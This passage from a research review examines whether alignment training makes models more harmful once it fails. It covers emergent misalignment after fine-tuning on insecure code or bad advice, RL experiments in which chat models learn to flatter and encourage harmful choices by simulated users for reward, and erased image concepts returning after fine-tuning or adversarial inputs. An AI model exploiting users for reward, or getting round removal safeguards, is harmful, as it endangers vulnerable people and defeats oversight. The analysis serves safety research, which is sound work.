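The added accounts made up about 1% of the training text. All four models then went through the same post-training, which included safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with accounts of well-behaved AI still made misaligned choices less often (9% of the time) than the one trained on ordinary web text (34%).

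This advantage gave no reliable protection against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned each of the four models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice, and every resulting model was misaligned. The rates varied, but no type of pre-training was consistently better than the others. After the financial training, the model pre-trained on text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

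All four models had the same safety training, so the experiment doesn't include a never-aligned model. It does test whether a model that starts out more aligned is hit harder, and it found no consistent sign of that. With only one trained model of each type, though, it could have missed a small difference.

### A safety buffer that depends on the setting

Wang and colleagues' results with o3-mini suggest that safety training can help protect models against misalignment during reinforcement learning. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) studied this in 11 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models talked to simulated users and earned rewards for satisfying them. Half the users wanted approval for something unwise, such as taking up smoking to stay thin, and the other half were open to sensible advice.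 A model could satisfy both groups without doing harm, but encouraging the first group's bad ideas was an easy way to earn a high reward.

The researchers scored harmful behaviour from 1 to 10, then subtracted the average score for the sensible users from the average for the approval-seeking ones. A large gap means the model has learned to exploit the users who reward it for harm. Whether the gap grew or shrank with model size depended on the setting.

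| Setting | Harmful behaviour | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Life coach talking to a client | Encouraging an existing problem, such as drug use | −0.84 |
| General chatbot giving advice | Encouraging a harmful action the user hasn't tried before | +0.81 |
| General chatbot discussing politics | Adopting the user's political views | +0.72 |

The first two settings are similar, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the second one step by step to find out why its results differed. Describing the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and greater harm. When they also stated that some users were vulnerable and made all users write in the same style, larger models became less harmful, much as in the first setting. Larger models seem to respond better to clear signs that care is needed, but they are also better at noticing from a user's tone that flattery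 will be rewarded.

Safety training appears to have protected the larger models in the life-coach setting. Two 7-billion-parameter base models learned to exploit users about as much as the smallest chat models did, whereas chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. This is again the opposite of matched overshoot. But the base models lacked all post-training, not just safety training, and the researchers made this comparison only in the setting where larger chat models did well.

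In the life-coach setting, Qwen1.5 4B showed no increase in exploitation during the first half of training. Exploitation then rose sharply, and the model ended up more harmful than the two smaller models in its family. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that its safety training held for a while and that, once it failed, the model's greater ability made it better at exploiting people.

This isn't overshoot, because all the models in that comparison had been through alignment training. To find out whether losing its restraint made the 4B model worse than if it had never been aligned, researchers would need to train its base version in the same way. The 4B model does show that a safety-trained model can look fine for a long time under pressure and then change quickly. The starting scores didn't predict this, since the 4B model began with a gap of zero, just like the 7B and 14B models that withstood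 the pressure.

The study also differs from the insecure-code experiment in that users directly rewarded the harmful behaviour that the researchers measured. Its results therefore show how easily a model learns a particular harm, not how far that harm spreads to unrelated questions.

### Size, overtraining and how far aligned models fall

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, using two random seeds for most models, and compared how the versions completed the 240 sentences. A model counted as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard with both seeds, and three other models met it with one.

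Emergent misalignment was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity when GPT-4o was included. It also tended to appear late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the insecure-coding skill. The researchers couldn't stop GPT-4o's training partway, but training it more gently removed about three quarters of the effect. They therefore attribute emergent misalignment to overtraining.

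That description fits other data less well. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than 10% of what the model had learned. This may be partly because the test questions are about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the training. Still, Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on bad advice. The need for a very large model therefore seems specific to insecure code.

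Zhang and colleagues' results also make it seem less likely that learning the task can be cleanly separated from becoming misaligned. In most of their runs, misalignment grew as the model got better at predicting the bad data. They tried several schedules for training on risky financial advice, looking for one that would teach the task equally well with less misalignment. On the larger question sets, the best improvement was only about 4 points out of 100.

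The finding most relevant to safety training is a correlation of −0.60 between a model's initial alignment and the change in its alignment during insecure-code training, which Schreiber and Goldstein summarise as "the more aligned they start, the harder they fall". As with rebound, a bigger fall doesn't mean a lower final score, so the correlation doesn't show on its own that alignment makes models more fragile.

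The secure-code control weakens the finding further. A model's starting alignment barely predicted the gap between its versions fine-tuned on insecure and secure code (the correlation was −0.15, which could easily be chance). Highly aligned models thus seem to lose more from any fine-tuning on code, harmful or not. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that this is a general sensitivity to fine-tuning rather than a particular vulnerability to emergent misalignment.

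They also tested base models. The table shows how much worse the insecure version scored than the secure one on a 10-point scale for each seed.

| Model | Post-trained version | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06, 4.42 | 1.34, 2.29 |
| Llama 70B (versions 3.3 and 3.1) | 0.33, −0.37 | 0.99, 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.29, 0.24 | 0.34, 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22, 0.18 | 0.07 |

The effect was larger in the base models of Qwen3-30B and Llama 70B than in their post-trained versions, although the Llama pair compares two different releases. The 8B models showed almost no effect. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a clearly larger effect after post-training, but its two seeds differ by more than a point. The gap measures the added effect of insecure code rather than the model's final score, so it doesn't show which version of DeepSeek ended up more misaligned.

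Safety training isn't necessary for emergent misalignment, since base models and helpful-only models show it too. There is also little support for the claim that safety training makes it worse. The best-matched comparison with supervised fine-tuning found no meaningful difference, and safety-trained models did better with reinforcement learning. Only the DeepSeek-V3.1 result might suggest that it does. Settling the question would require final scores for both versions over several more seeds, and a helpful-only DeepSeek to separate the effect of safety training from the rest of post-training.

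## Do erased concepts come back stronger than before?

A fair never-aligned model is easier to find for concept erasure in image generators than for language models, because it is the same model before the erasure. N₀ is how often the unerased model produces the concept, such as a person or an artistic style, on request. A₁ is how often the erased model does so after a further change, such as fine-tuning. A good image model draws a familiar object almost every time, so N₀ can be close to 100%, which leaves little room for A₁ to exceed it if we only count how often the concept appears.

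### How a prompt guides the image

A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until an image is left. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the half-finished image, and the sampling program subtracts part of that noise. The prompt enters through *cross-attention* layers, which link each word to the parts of the image it should affect.

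The model can also predict the noise without a prompt. The difference between the two predictions is what the prompt contributes, and a technique called classifier-free guidance exaggerates it:

guided prediction = unprompted + α × (prompted − unprompted)

where α is greater than 1. A prediction in Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 16,384 numbers, but one is enough to show the idea. Suppose the model predicts 2 without a prompt and 5 for "a church". The word contributes a difference of 3, and with α = 3 the guided prediction is 2 + 3 × 3 = 11.

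### Steering away from a concept

Retraining a model on data that excludes a concept takes a lot of compute and may not remove the concept. Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on data without explicit images, yet it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts from 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) reports these figures and proposes a method that needs less compute, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which fine-tunes the finished model using only the concept's name.

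ESD uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and supplies the predictions for a new target:

target = unprompted − η × (prompted − unprompted)

The other copy learns to predict this target whenever the prompt names the concept. The number η sets the strength of the *negative guidance*. In the church example with η = 1, the target is 2 − 3 = −1. The model therefore learns to move as far from churches as it used to move toward them, rather than to ignore the word "church", which would give 2.

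The method assumes that the difference between the two predictions captures the concept. In the paper's supplement, Gandikota (2023) amplified such differences tenfold and decoded them into pictures, which clearly showed the styles and attributes in question. *Obliviate* (2026) applies negative guidance to image models that generate a picture piece by piece, as a language model generates text, and finds that a larger η generally erases more but lowers image quality.

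The effect also depends on which weights the training changes. Changing only the cross-attention weights removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and barely affects other artists. Changing the other weights removes parts of his style from many artists' work, but it works better for removing nudity, because a model can produce nudity that the prompt doesn't mention. Later experiments contradict Gandikota and colleagues' claim that the removal is permanent and that even a user with access to the weights cannot circumvent it.

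### Editing the attention weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, needs no training. It calculates new cross-attention weights W directly from the old ones by minimising

Σ ‖W cᵢ − W_old c*‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the concepts to erase. It makes the weights produce, for each concept's text embedding cᵢ, the output they used to produce for a substitute c*, such as "art" for a particular artist. The second sum covers the concepts to preserve and keeps their outputs unchanged. The formula has an exact solution, so an edit takes less than a minute. The method could remove 100 artists with little loss of image quality, but at 500 the quality collapsed.

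The table extends the church example, on the assumption that neither method changes the unprompted prediction and that UCE makes the model treat "church" as "building", for which it predicts 3.

| Version | Prediction for "church" | Guided prediction, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 11 |
| UCE | 3 | 5 |
| ESD, η = 1 | −1 | −7 |
| ESD, η = 2 | −4 | −16 |

ESD pushes the prediction past the neutral value of 2, while UCE redirects it to a neighbouring concept. Undoing either change would return the prediction to 5, and nothing in the erasure itself would push it above 5.

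### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

A diffusion model might still have the knowledge needed to draw a church after that concept has been erased. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *avoidance*, where the model steers away from the concept when a prompt names it, from *destruction*, where the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept by any route. We can't tell which has happened by using an ordinary prompt, because a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even for a meaningless string of letters. A picture without a church therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge needed to draw one.

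Lu and colleagues therefore tested for the concept in other ways. They searched for unusual inputs that would make the erased model produce it, gave that model a picture the original model had begun, and added noise during generation so that the model could move further from its usual path. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in the results, and the last column shows how well each model still drew unrelated concepts.

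| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Searched-for input | Picture begun by the original | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention weights | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD, other weights | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
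| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

UCE and ESD look like avoidance. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make images of the concept less likely, looks most like destruction, but it did the most damage to unrelated concepts. STEREO, which combines a search for adversarial prompts with fine-tuning, resisted the search for inputs but completed a fair number of the unfinished pictures, so one test isn't enough. The original model had already run 10 of the 50 steps on those pictures, though, so some of the concept may have been there before the erased model took over.

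Lu and colleagues also found that the task-vector model, which did well on the other tests, could still recognisably fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues worked backwards from images of erased concepts to the starting noise that would produce them. For all nine erasure methods they examined, they found noise that reproduced the images well and was often about as probable as it would be in an unerased model. Because their search starts from the image it is trying to reproduce, it shows that the model can still generate that image, but not that a prompt is likely to produce it.

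A similar gap appears in machine unlearning research more generally. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that many methods seem to succeed mainly because a model's last-layer features no longer line up with its classifier.

### Concepts that return after unrelated training

If the knowledge survives erasure, training on something else may be enough to bring it back. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this *concept resurgence* in *Unstable Unlearning*. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4, then fine-tuned each erased model on related but harmless material. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained the model on 250 pictures of ten others. After erasing cars, ships and birds, they trained it on subjects such as trout and roses. The table shows how often automatic classifiers found the erased content before and after this fine-tuning.

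| Erasure method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | not tested |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
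| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

The increases are very large, but they don't overshoot the original rates. The classifier recognises over 99% of celebrity pictures from the unerased model, slightly more than the highest restored rate of 96.5%. For objects, several rates are so close to 100% that overshoot would be almost impossible to see. There is no unerased rate for unsafe content, but four methods that began between 32% and 84% all finished between 84% and 88%, as they would if they were returning to the same original rate.

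The fictional character Iron Man came back less often. After fine-tuning, the rate was highest with EraseDiff (37%) and zero with UCE, but this test used only five prompts with five random seeds each.

UCE resisted resurgence best, which is surprising because it did worst when Lu and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model produce an erased concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE lasts because it ties the erased concept's name directly to a broader concept. Fine-tuning on pictures of other celebrities would then do little to change what the erased name means, while a search for inputs can bypass the name altogether. An erasure can therefore be shallow and still survive ordinary fine-tuning. UCE was also poor at removing unsafe content in the first place, perhaps because no single word stands for such content.

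Erasing more concepts made resurgence worse with only one of the seven methods, ESD. With ESD, resurgence rose sharply as the researchers erased more celebrities or objects.

After fine-tuning, erased concepts sometimes appeared in pictures of something else. A model asked for an aeroplane might produce a car, even though cars had been erased. Suriyakumar and colleagues call this *incidental resurgence*. It differs from the ironic rebound that can follow a "do not" instruction, because these prompts never mention the erased object. It was rare, occurring in at most 0.77% of about 2,000 prompts, and three methods showed none. The researchers counted only mistakes that the erased model had not made before fine-tuning, and did not compare them with the unerased model's. If the unerased model never makes the same mistakes, this could be a small overshoot.

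They explain resurgence with a simplified linear model. Training on new images changes the weights in certain directions, and if these overlap with the directions that held the erased concept, the training can partly restore it. Their formula depends on the smallest overlap, which is zero if any training direction misses the erased concept, so it guarantees a return only in special cases. It also gives a minimum for the first movement back but no maximum, so it can't determine whether the concept will come back stronger than before.

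*The Illusion of Unlearning* also reports that erased concepts revive after fine-tuning on general or unrelated prompts. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* reports that leading methods for removing unsafe content largely fail after entirely benign fine-tuning.

### Styles that score higher than the original

The main evidence for overshoot comes from Liu and Zhang (2025). *Erased or Dormant?* reports that some recovered styles surpass the original model. Liu and Zhang used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion v1.4, then tried to restore each one in two ways. The first was DreamBooth, a common method for teaching an image model a new subject from a few pictures, and they used pictures of the erased concept. The second, reverse guidance, needed no pictures and reversed ESD's guidance to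 train the model toward the concept.

For objects, the score is the share of images that an image classifier labels correctly. For styles, it is the similarity between an image and a description such as "a Van Gogh-style painting", as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The UCE style averages below are calculated from the scores for individual painters, because the paper's printed averages for the original and erased models don't match those scores.

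| Erased with | Original | Erased | After reverse guidance | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, objects | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE, objects | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |
| ESD, styles | 0.219 | 0.093 | 0.217 | 0.666 |
| UCE, styles | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.259 | 0.459 |

The striking results are the style scores after DreamBooth. Caravaggio's score went from 0.226 in the original model to 0.099 after ESD and 0.971 after recovery. But DreamBooth trained the model on examples of the style, so the new score reflects those pictures as well as any knowledge that survived erasure. Liu and Zhang attribute the gain to guidance from the pictures. An unerased model might improve just as much after the same training, but they did not test one, so N₁ is missing.

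The highest scores are also hard to interpret. In the UCE paper, images from the original Stable Diffusion score about 0.31 on average for similarity to their own captions. A score of 0.971 is about three times that, so the two papers probably didn't calculate similarity the same way. A high score doesn't necessarily mean a better picture either, since a model could get one by copying the most obvious features of a few reference paintings.

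Reverse guidance is a better test because it adds no pictures. It brought the ESD-erased styles back to 0.217, close to the original 0.219. The ESD-erased objects ended 1.8 points above the original on average, but most of that came from gas pumps, which rose from 65.8% to 80.0%. The UCE-erased objects stayed well below their original level. Two UCE-erased styles clearly exceeded their original levels, with Van Gogh rising from 0.189 to 0.291 and Rembrandt from 0.186 to 0.328. The other three painters ended close to their original levels.

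The recovery target could explain those two gains. It adds the concept's difference to the prediction for a broader category instead of to the unprompted prediction. In the church example, the difference is 3 and the prediction for "building" is also 3, so the target is 6, although the original model predicted 5. A model that learned this target perfectly would therefore overshoot the original even if the erasure had done no damage.

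It is also unclear how much of the recovery reflects hidden knowledge. Liu and Zhang say reverse guidance draws on signals inside the erased model. But an ESD-erased model predicts −1 for "church" and 2 without a prompt, so amplifying the difference between its predictions would push it further from churches. The published formula makes more sense if the original model supplies the predictions, as the notation seems to imply. In that case, the erased model may partly be relearning from the original, so a final score close to the original's would be unsurprising.

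### Does recovery retrace the erasure?

A large image model has too many weights for anyone to trace how an erased concept returns. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead studies tiny two-layer networks trained on logical formulas. A formula is true if all the variables in at least one of its clauses are true, and each clause stands for a concept. Researchers can read which clauses the network has learned directly from the first layer's weights.

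Researchers erased a clause from a network in three ways, then trained the network again. Two of the methods, task-vector erasure and gradient ascent, left the original weights almost intact. Training on the other clauses restored the erased one within 60 rounds in 83% of cases after task-vector erasure and in 46% after gradient ascent. The third method trained a new network to copy the old one without the sensitive data. This gave the clauses a different structure, and training on the other clauses never restored the erased one.

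The researchers then compared the direction of recovery with the direction back to the original weights. For each recovery movement, they divided the length of the component along the line of the erasure by the movement's total length. A random movement would score about 0.42 on average for a clause with four variables. After task-vector erasure, recovery ran almost parallel to the erasure, with averages from 0.91 to 1.00 overall and at least 0.97 for the erased clauses.

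This favours reversion, because later training seems to undo the erasure rather than create something new. It also resembles the pull toward earlier training in the elasticity experiments. But the measure gives only the direction of recovery, not where it stops. Suppose returning to the original weights takes a move of (−4, −3), a distance of 5.

| Recovery movement | Share along the line | Distance covered along the line |
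|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1) | 0.98 | 2.2, less than halfway back |
| (−6, −3) | 0.98 | 6.6, past the original |

Both movements get the same score, though only the second overshoots. The simplicity of the networks may also explain some of the alignment. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so erasure and recovery may both just raise or lower their weights together, which would put the two changes on the same line whatever the cause. Kodama and colleagues leave open whether the result applies to larger models.

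### Making erasure last

Stable Diffusion shows evidence of a similar pull toward the original model. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied its attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Some heads hardly change when people fine-tune the model on new subjects. When the researchers fine-tuned erased models, these stable heads' outputs stayed closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs did. An erasure stored in the stable heads may therefore be easy for later training to undo.

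Their method, SHACE, erases a concept with negative guidance but keeps the 30 most stable heads fixed, so the erasure has to change other parts of the model. They tested it by erasing guns and then using DreamBooth to teach the model about a particular dog from four pictures. The table shows how often attempts to produce a gun succeeded, first on a basic test and then with adversarial prompts. ResAlign is an earlier method designed to withstand fine-tuning.

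| Erasure method | Basic test, before → after | Adversarial prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 20% → 51% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 36% → 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 36% → 56% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |
| SHACE, no heads fixed | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% |
| SHACE, 30 random heads fixed | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% |
| SHACE, 30 least stable heads fixed | 0% → 4% | 28% → 38% |

ESD's 24% is far below the 95% that Suriyakumar and colleagues found for celebrities. The tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that pictures of a dog have less in common with pictures of guns than pictures of two celebrities have with each other. These main results compare the erased models only with one another, so they measure how long erasure lasts, not whether the concept comes back stronger than in unerased Stable Diffusion.

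The last three rows only partly support the explanation based on stable heads. Fixing no heads led to a large recovery, but fixing any 30 heads prevented most of it on the basic test, even when they were the least stable ones. Choosing the stable heads mainly helped against adversarial prompts, and most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning. The benefit may therefore come largely from limiting how much of the model the erasure can change. Li and colleagues also caution that neither SHACE nor other weight-editing methods can guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone trains the model on it again.

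## Does learning what to avoid also teach a model the opposite?

Negative guidance uses an image model's own concept of a church to train it to avoid generating churches. Safety training may work similarly in a language model. If a model must recognise harm to avoid it, training it to hold back also preserves its knowledge of what harm looks like, and a perturbation might remove the restraint but leave the knowledge. The Waluigi hypothesis is a related idea about good and bad characters. If either idea is right, alignment training could itself make a model worse than a never-aligned one once the restraint fails.

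### The argument from recognition

The argument about concepts has four steps:

1. To avoid something selectively, a model must detect it.
2. Training the model to avoid it therefore keeps the model's representation of it, and may sharpen it.
3. A perturbation can break the avoidance and leave the representation intact.
4. The representation then drives the model's behaviour more strongly than it would in a model that never learned to avoid anything.

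The first step is hard to dispute. The chat models that Kissane and colleagues tested refused most harmful requests and very few harmless ones, so they must have been telling the two apart. The second step is only partly established. Representations of harmful content survive alignment training, but base models already respond differently to harmful requests, so it is less clear that the training sharpens them. The third step also has good support, since ablating the refusal direction removes most refusals from many chat models, and some attacks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

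These three steps predict only reversion. If an email filter that recognises and deletes spam stops deleting it, spam returns to its level before the filter was installed, however good the filter has become at recognising it. Overshoot needs the fourth step, in which recognising something pushes the model toward producing it. This is more plausible in a language model than in a spam filter, because the activations that represent a word can also make the model more likely to write it.

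### Instructions not to mention something

Psychologists call this kind of backfiring in people *ironic rebound*. In a 1987 experiment, Daniel Wegner and colleagues told people not to think of a white bear, and found that trying to suppress the thought could make it more prominent. Three recent studies test for a similar effect in language models, but all three use instructions rather than training. An instruction puts the forbidden concept into the prompt, while safety training changes the weights, so these studies are only indirect evidence about alignment.

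Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, wrote 5,000 prompts that name a topic, tell the model not to mention a certain word, and then add up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. The distractor was either text related to the topic, grammatical filler or repetition. In nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next:

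rebound = log₂ p(word after this distractor) − average log₂ p(word after the longest distractors)

The result is in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the probability. If the word has a probability of 0.8% soon after the instruction and 0.1% after the longest distractors, the rebound is 3 bits.

Most of the models showed clear rebound soon after the instruction, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none. Distractors of related text generally produced the strongest rebound, and repetition the weakest. According to the paper's abstract, rebound grows with longer distractors, but the detailed results show it fading. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distractor type, rebound had halved by the 23rd percentile of distractor length.

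The choice of baseline makes these results hard to interpret. A word that has just appeared in a prompt is often more likely to appear again, whether or not the prompt forbids it, and this measure would count that as rebound. To show that the "do not" backfires, the researchers would need to compare a prompt that forbids the word with one that mentions it without forbidding it.

Mann and colleagues also switched off attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to see what each one did. About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more likely and 30% made it less likely, though a few heads in the middle layers caused most of the effect. This fits the third step of the argument, because damaging only the heads that suppress the word would leave the heads that promote it intact.

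Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 questions, with and without a ban on the obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more. The table shows how the ban changed the word's probability, split by whether the model's top answer obeyed the ban.

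| Probability without the ban | Outcome | Number of questions | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Obeyed | 465 | −0.90 |
| 80% or more | Broken | 438 | −0.19 |
| Below 20% | Obeyed | 942 | −0.02 |
| Below 20% | Broken | 62 | +0.41 |

The apparent rebound in the last row covers only 62 of the 1,004 questions with an unlikely answer. It partly reflects how the groups were chosen, since a model that breaks a ban must give the word a high probability. Across all 1,004 questions, the average change was close to zero. Over the whole set, the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Rana concludes that naming a word can prime the model to produce it, but that most failures happen because the suppression never takes effect.

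The experiment also shows that the suppression happens in the late layers. When the model obeyed a ban on a very likely word, the word's probability rose until about layer 25 of 28 and then fell. Rana replaced the late-layer activations with those from the same question without the ban, and the word's probability rose by up to 0.38. This comes close to disabling only the negation. But because the replacement activations came from a run without the ban, the experiment tests whether the probability returns toward its ordinary level, not whether it can rise above that level.

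*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) compares banning a concept with plainly mentioning it. The study used 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and self-harm, and 136 everyday contexts such as "Describe an arctic environment." Each context appeared in four ways: alone, with a request to include the concept, with a ban on the concept, and with a ban on something unrelated. In another version, the ban described the concept without naming it, for example as a large white mammal living in arctic regions. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, then scored how recoverable the concept was on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average scores for the version in which the ban didn't name the concept.

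| Model | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

A forbidden concept was far easier to recover than an absent one, but harder than a requested one. The gap between forbidden and requested concepts was narrower when the ban named the concept. In Llama's final layer, the scores at the concept's own tokens were 0.85 for a ban and 0.87 for a request, and in one early layer the ban scored slightly higher, at 0.88 against 0.87. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that the concept persists under a ban, but their results don't consistently support the stronger white bear effect, in which forbidding something would make it more active than mentioning it.

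The models' written answers show even less sign of a backfire. When the prompt forbade a concept, answers scored 0.284 for similarity in meaning to that concept, compared with 0.275 when the prompt didn't mention it. But they scored 0.299 when the prompt forbade something unrelated instead, so the small rise doesn't seem to come from forbidding that particular concept.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that no answer under a ban named the forbidden concept, but this may not mean much because their analysis excluded answers that broke the ban. The direct-ban condition has 375 answers, while the three conditions that didn't forbid the concept have 408 each. If all 33 missing answers broke the ban, the true rate was about 8%, close to the 10% for prompts that didn't mention the concept.

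### How preference training reduces toxicity

Training is a more direct test than instructions because the prompt doesn't have to mention what the model should avoid. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Medium, a small base model, to prefer non-toxic continuations over toxic ones. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. On 1,199 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

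To find out how, they looked at the MLP layers, which transform the information at each token. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the list of activations coming into the layer, and kᵢ is the pattern that neuron i responds to. The better x matches the pattern, the larger mᵢ becomes, while σ pushes negative matches close to zero. The neuron adds the vector vᵢ to the model's activations. In GPT-2, some of these vectors make insults and swear words more likely.

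Training barely changed any of the model's weights, including the toxic vectors, but the toxic neurons became less active. Many tiny changes across the layers had shifted x so that it matched those neurons' patterns less closely.

Suppose a toxic neuron responds to the pattern k = (1, −1), and a rude prompt produces the activations x = (3, 1). The match is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2, so the neuron adds 2v, where v is its output vector. If training shifts x to (2, 3), the match drops to −1 and the neuron adds almost nothing, although v hasn't changed. Undoing the shift would return the match to 2 but not raise it above that.

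Lee and colleagues describe the toxic ability as bypassed rather than removed. They report that re-activating the toxic vectors reverted the model to its earlier toxic behaviour. In their account, training steers the activations around the toxic neurons before those neurons become fully active. This differs from the argument about recognition because no part of the model detects toxicity for another part to veto.

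Later work found that these neurons explain only a small part of the effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) gave four base models the same kind of training. Then, in an untrained copy of each model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after training. If DPO worked mainly by quieting those neurons, this should have reproduced most of the improvement.

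| Model | Toxicity before training | After training | Toxic neurons changed | All helpful changes copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, with the highest share in GPT-2, the model in the earlier study. Most of the reduction came from small changes across very many neurons. Some neurons that push toward toxicity became less active, while others that push away from it became more active. DPO therefore also strengthens alternatives to toxic language, and this doesn't require the model to represent toxicity in more detail.

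Yang and colleagues found that between 52% and 58% of neurons changed during training in a way that reduced toxicity, measured along a direction that separates toxic from non-toxic text. The rest changed in a way that increased it, and the model became less toxic only because the helpful changes outweighed the harmful ones. A perturbation that undid the helpful changes but left the harmful ones in place could make the model more toxic than it was before training.

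The last column of the table shows the effect of copying only the helpful changes. This reduced toxicity more than the full training had in GPT-2 and Mistral, but slightly less in Llama and Gemma, which suggests that the harmful changes matter in some models. Yang and colleagues don't report a test of the harmful changes alone. An ordinary perturbation would also be unlikely to separate the neurons with helpful changes from those with harmful ones so neatly, and one that weakened both kinds of change equally would just move the model back toward its starting point.

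### The Waluigi hypothesis

Cleo Nardo proposed the Waluigi hypothesis in 2023. Luigi is a hero in Nintendo's Mario games and Waluigi is his villainous counterpart. The hypothesis says that after training a model to have some desirable property, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A language model imitates the many characters in its training text, and its next reply reflects a mixture of the characters who might be speaking.
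2. Describing a character as good, or forbidding it to do something, also suggests a story in which someone breaks the rules.
3. Once the model has a detailed good character, the opposite one is easy to specify, because it has the same traits with their signs reversed.
4. Bad characters often pretend to be good, while good characters rarely pretend to be bad. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence against a bad character, but one bad act is strong evidence against a good one.
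5. Training that rewards good behaviour can't distinguish a good character from a bad one who is pretending, so the bad one stays in the mixture.

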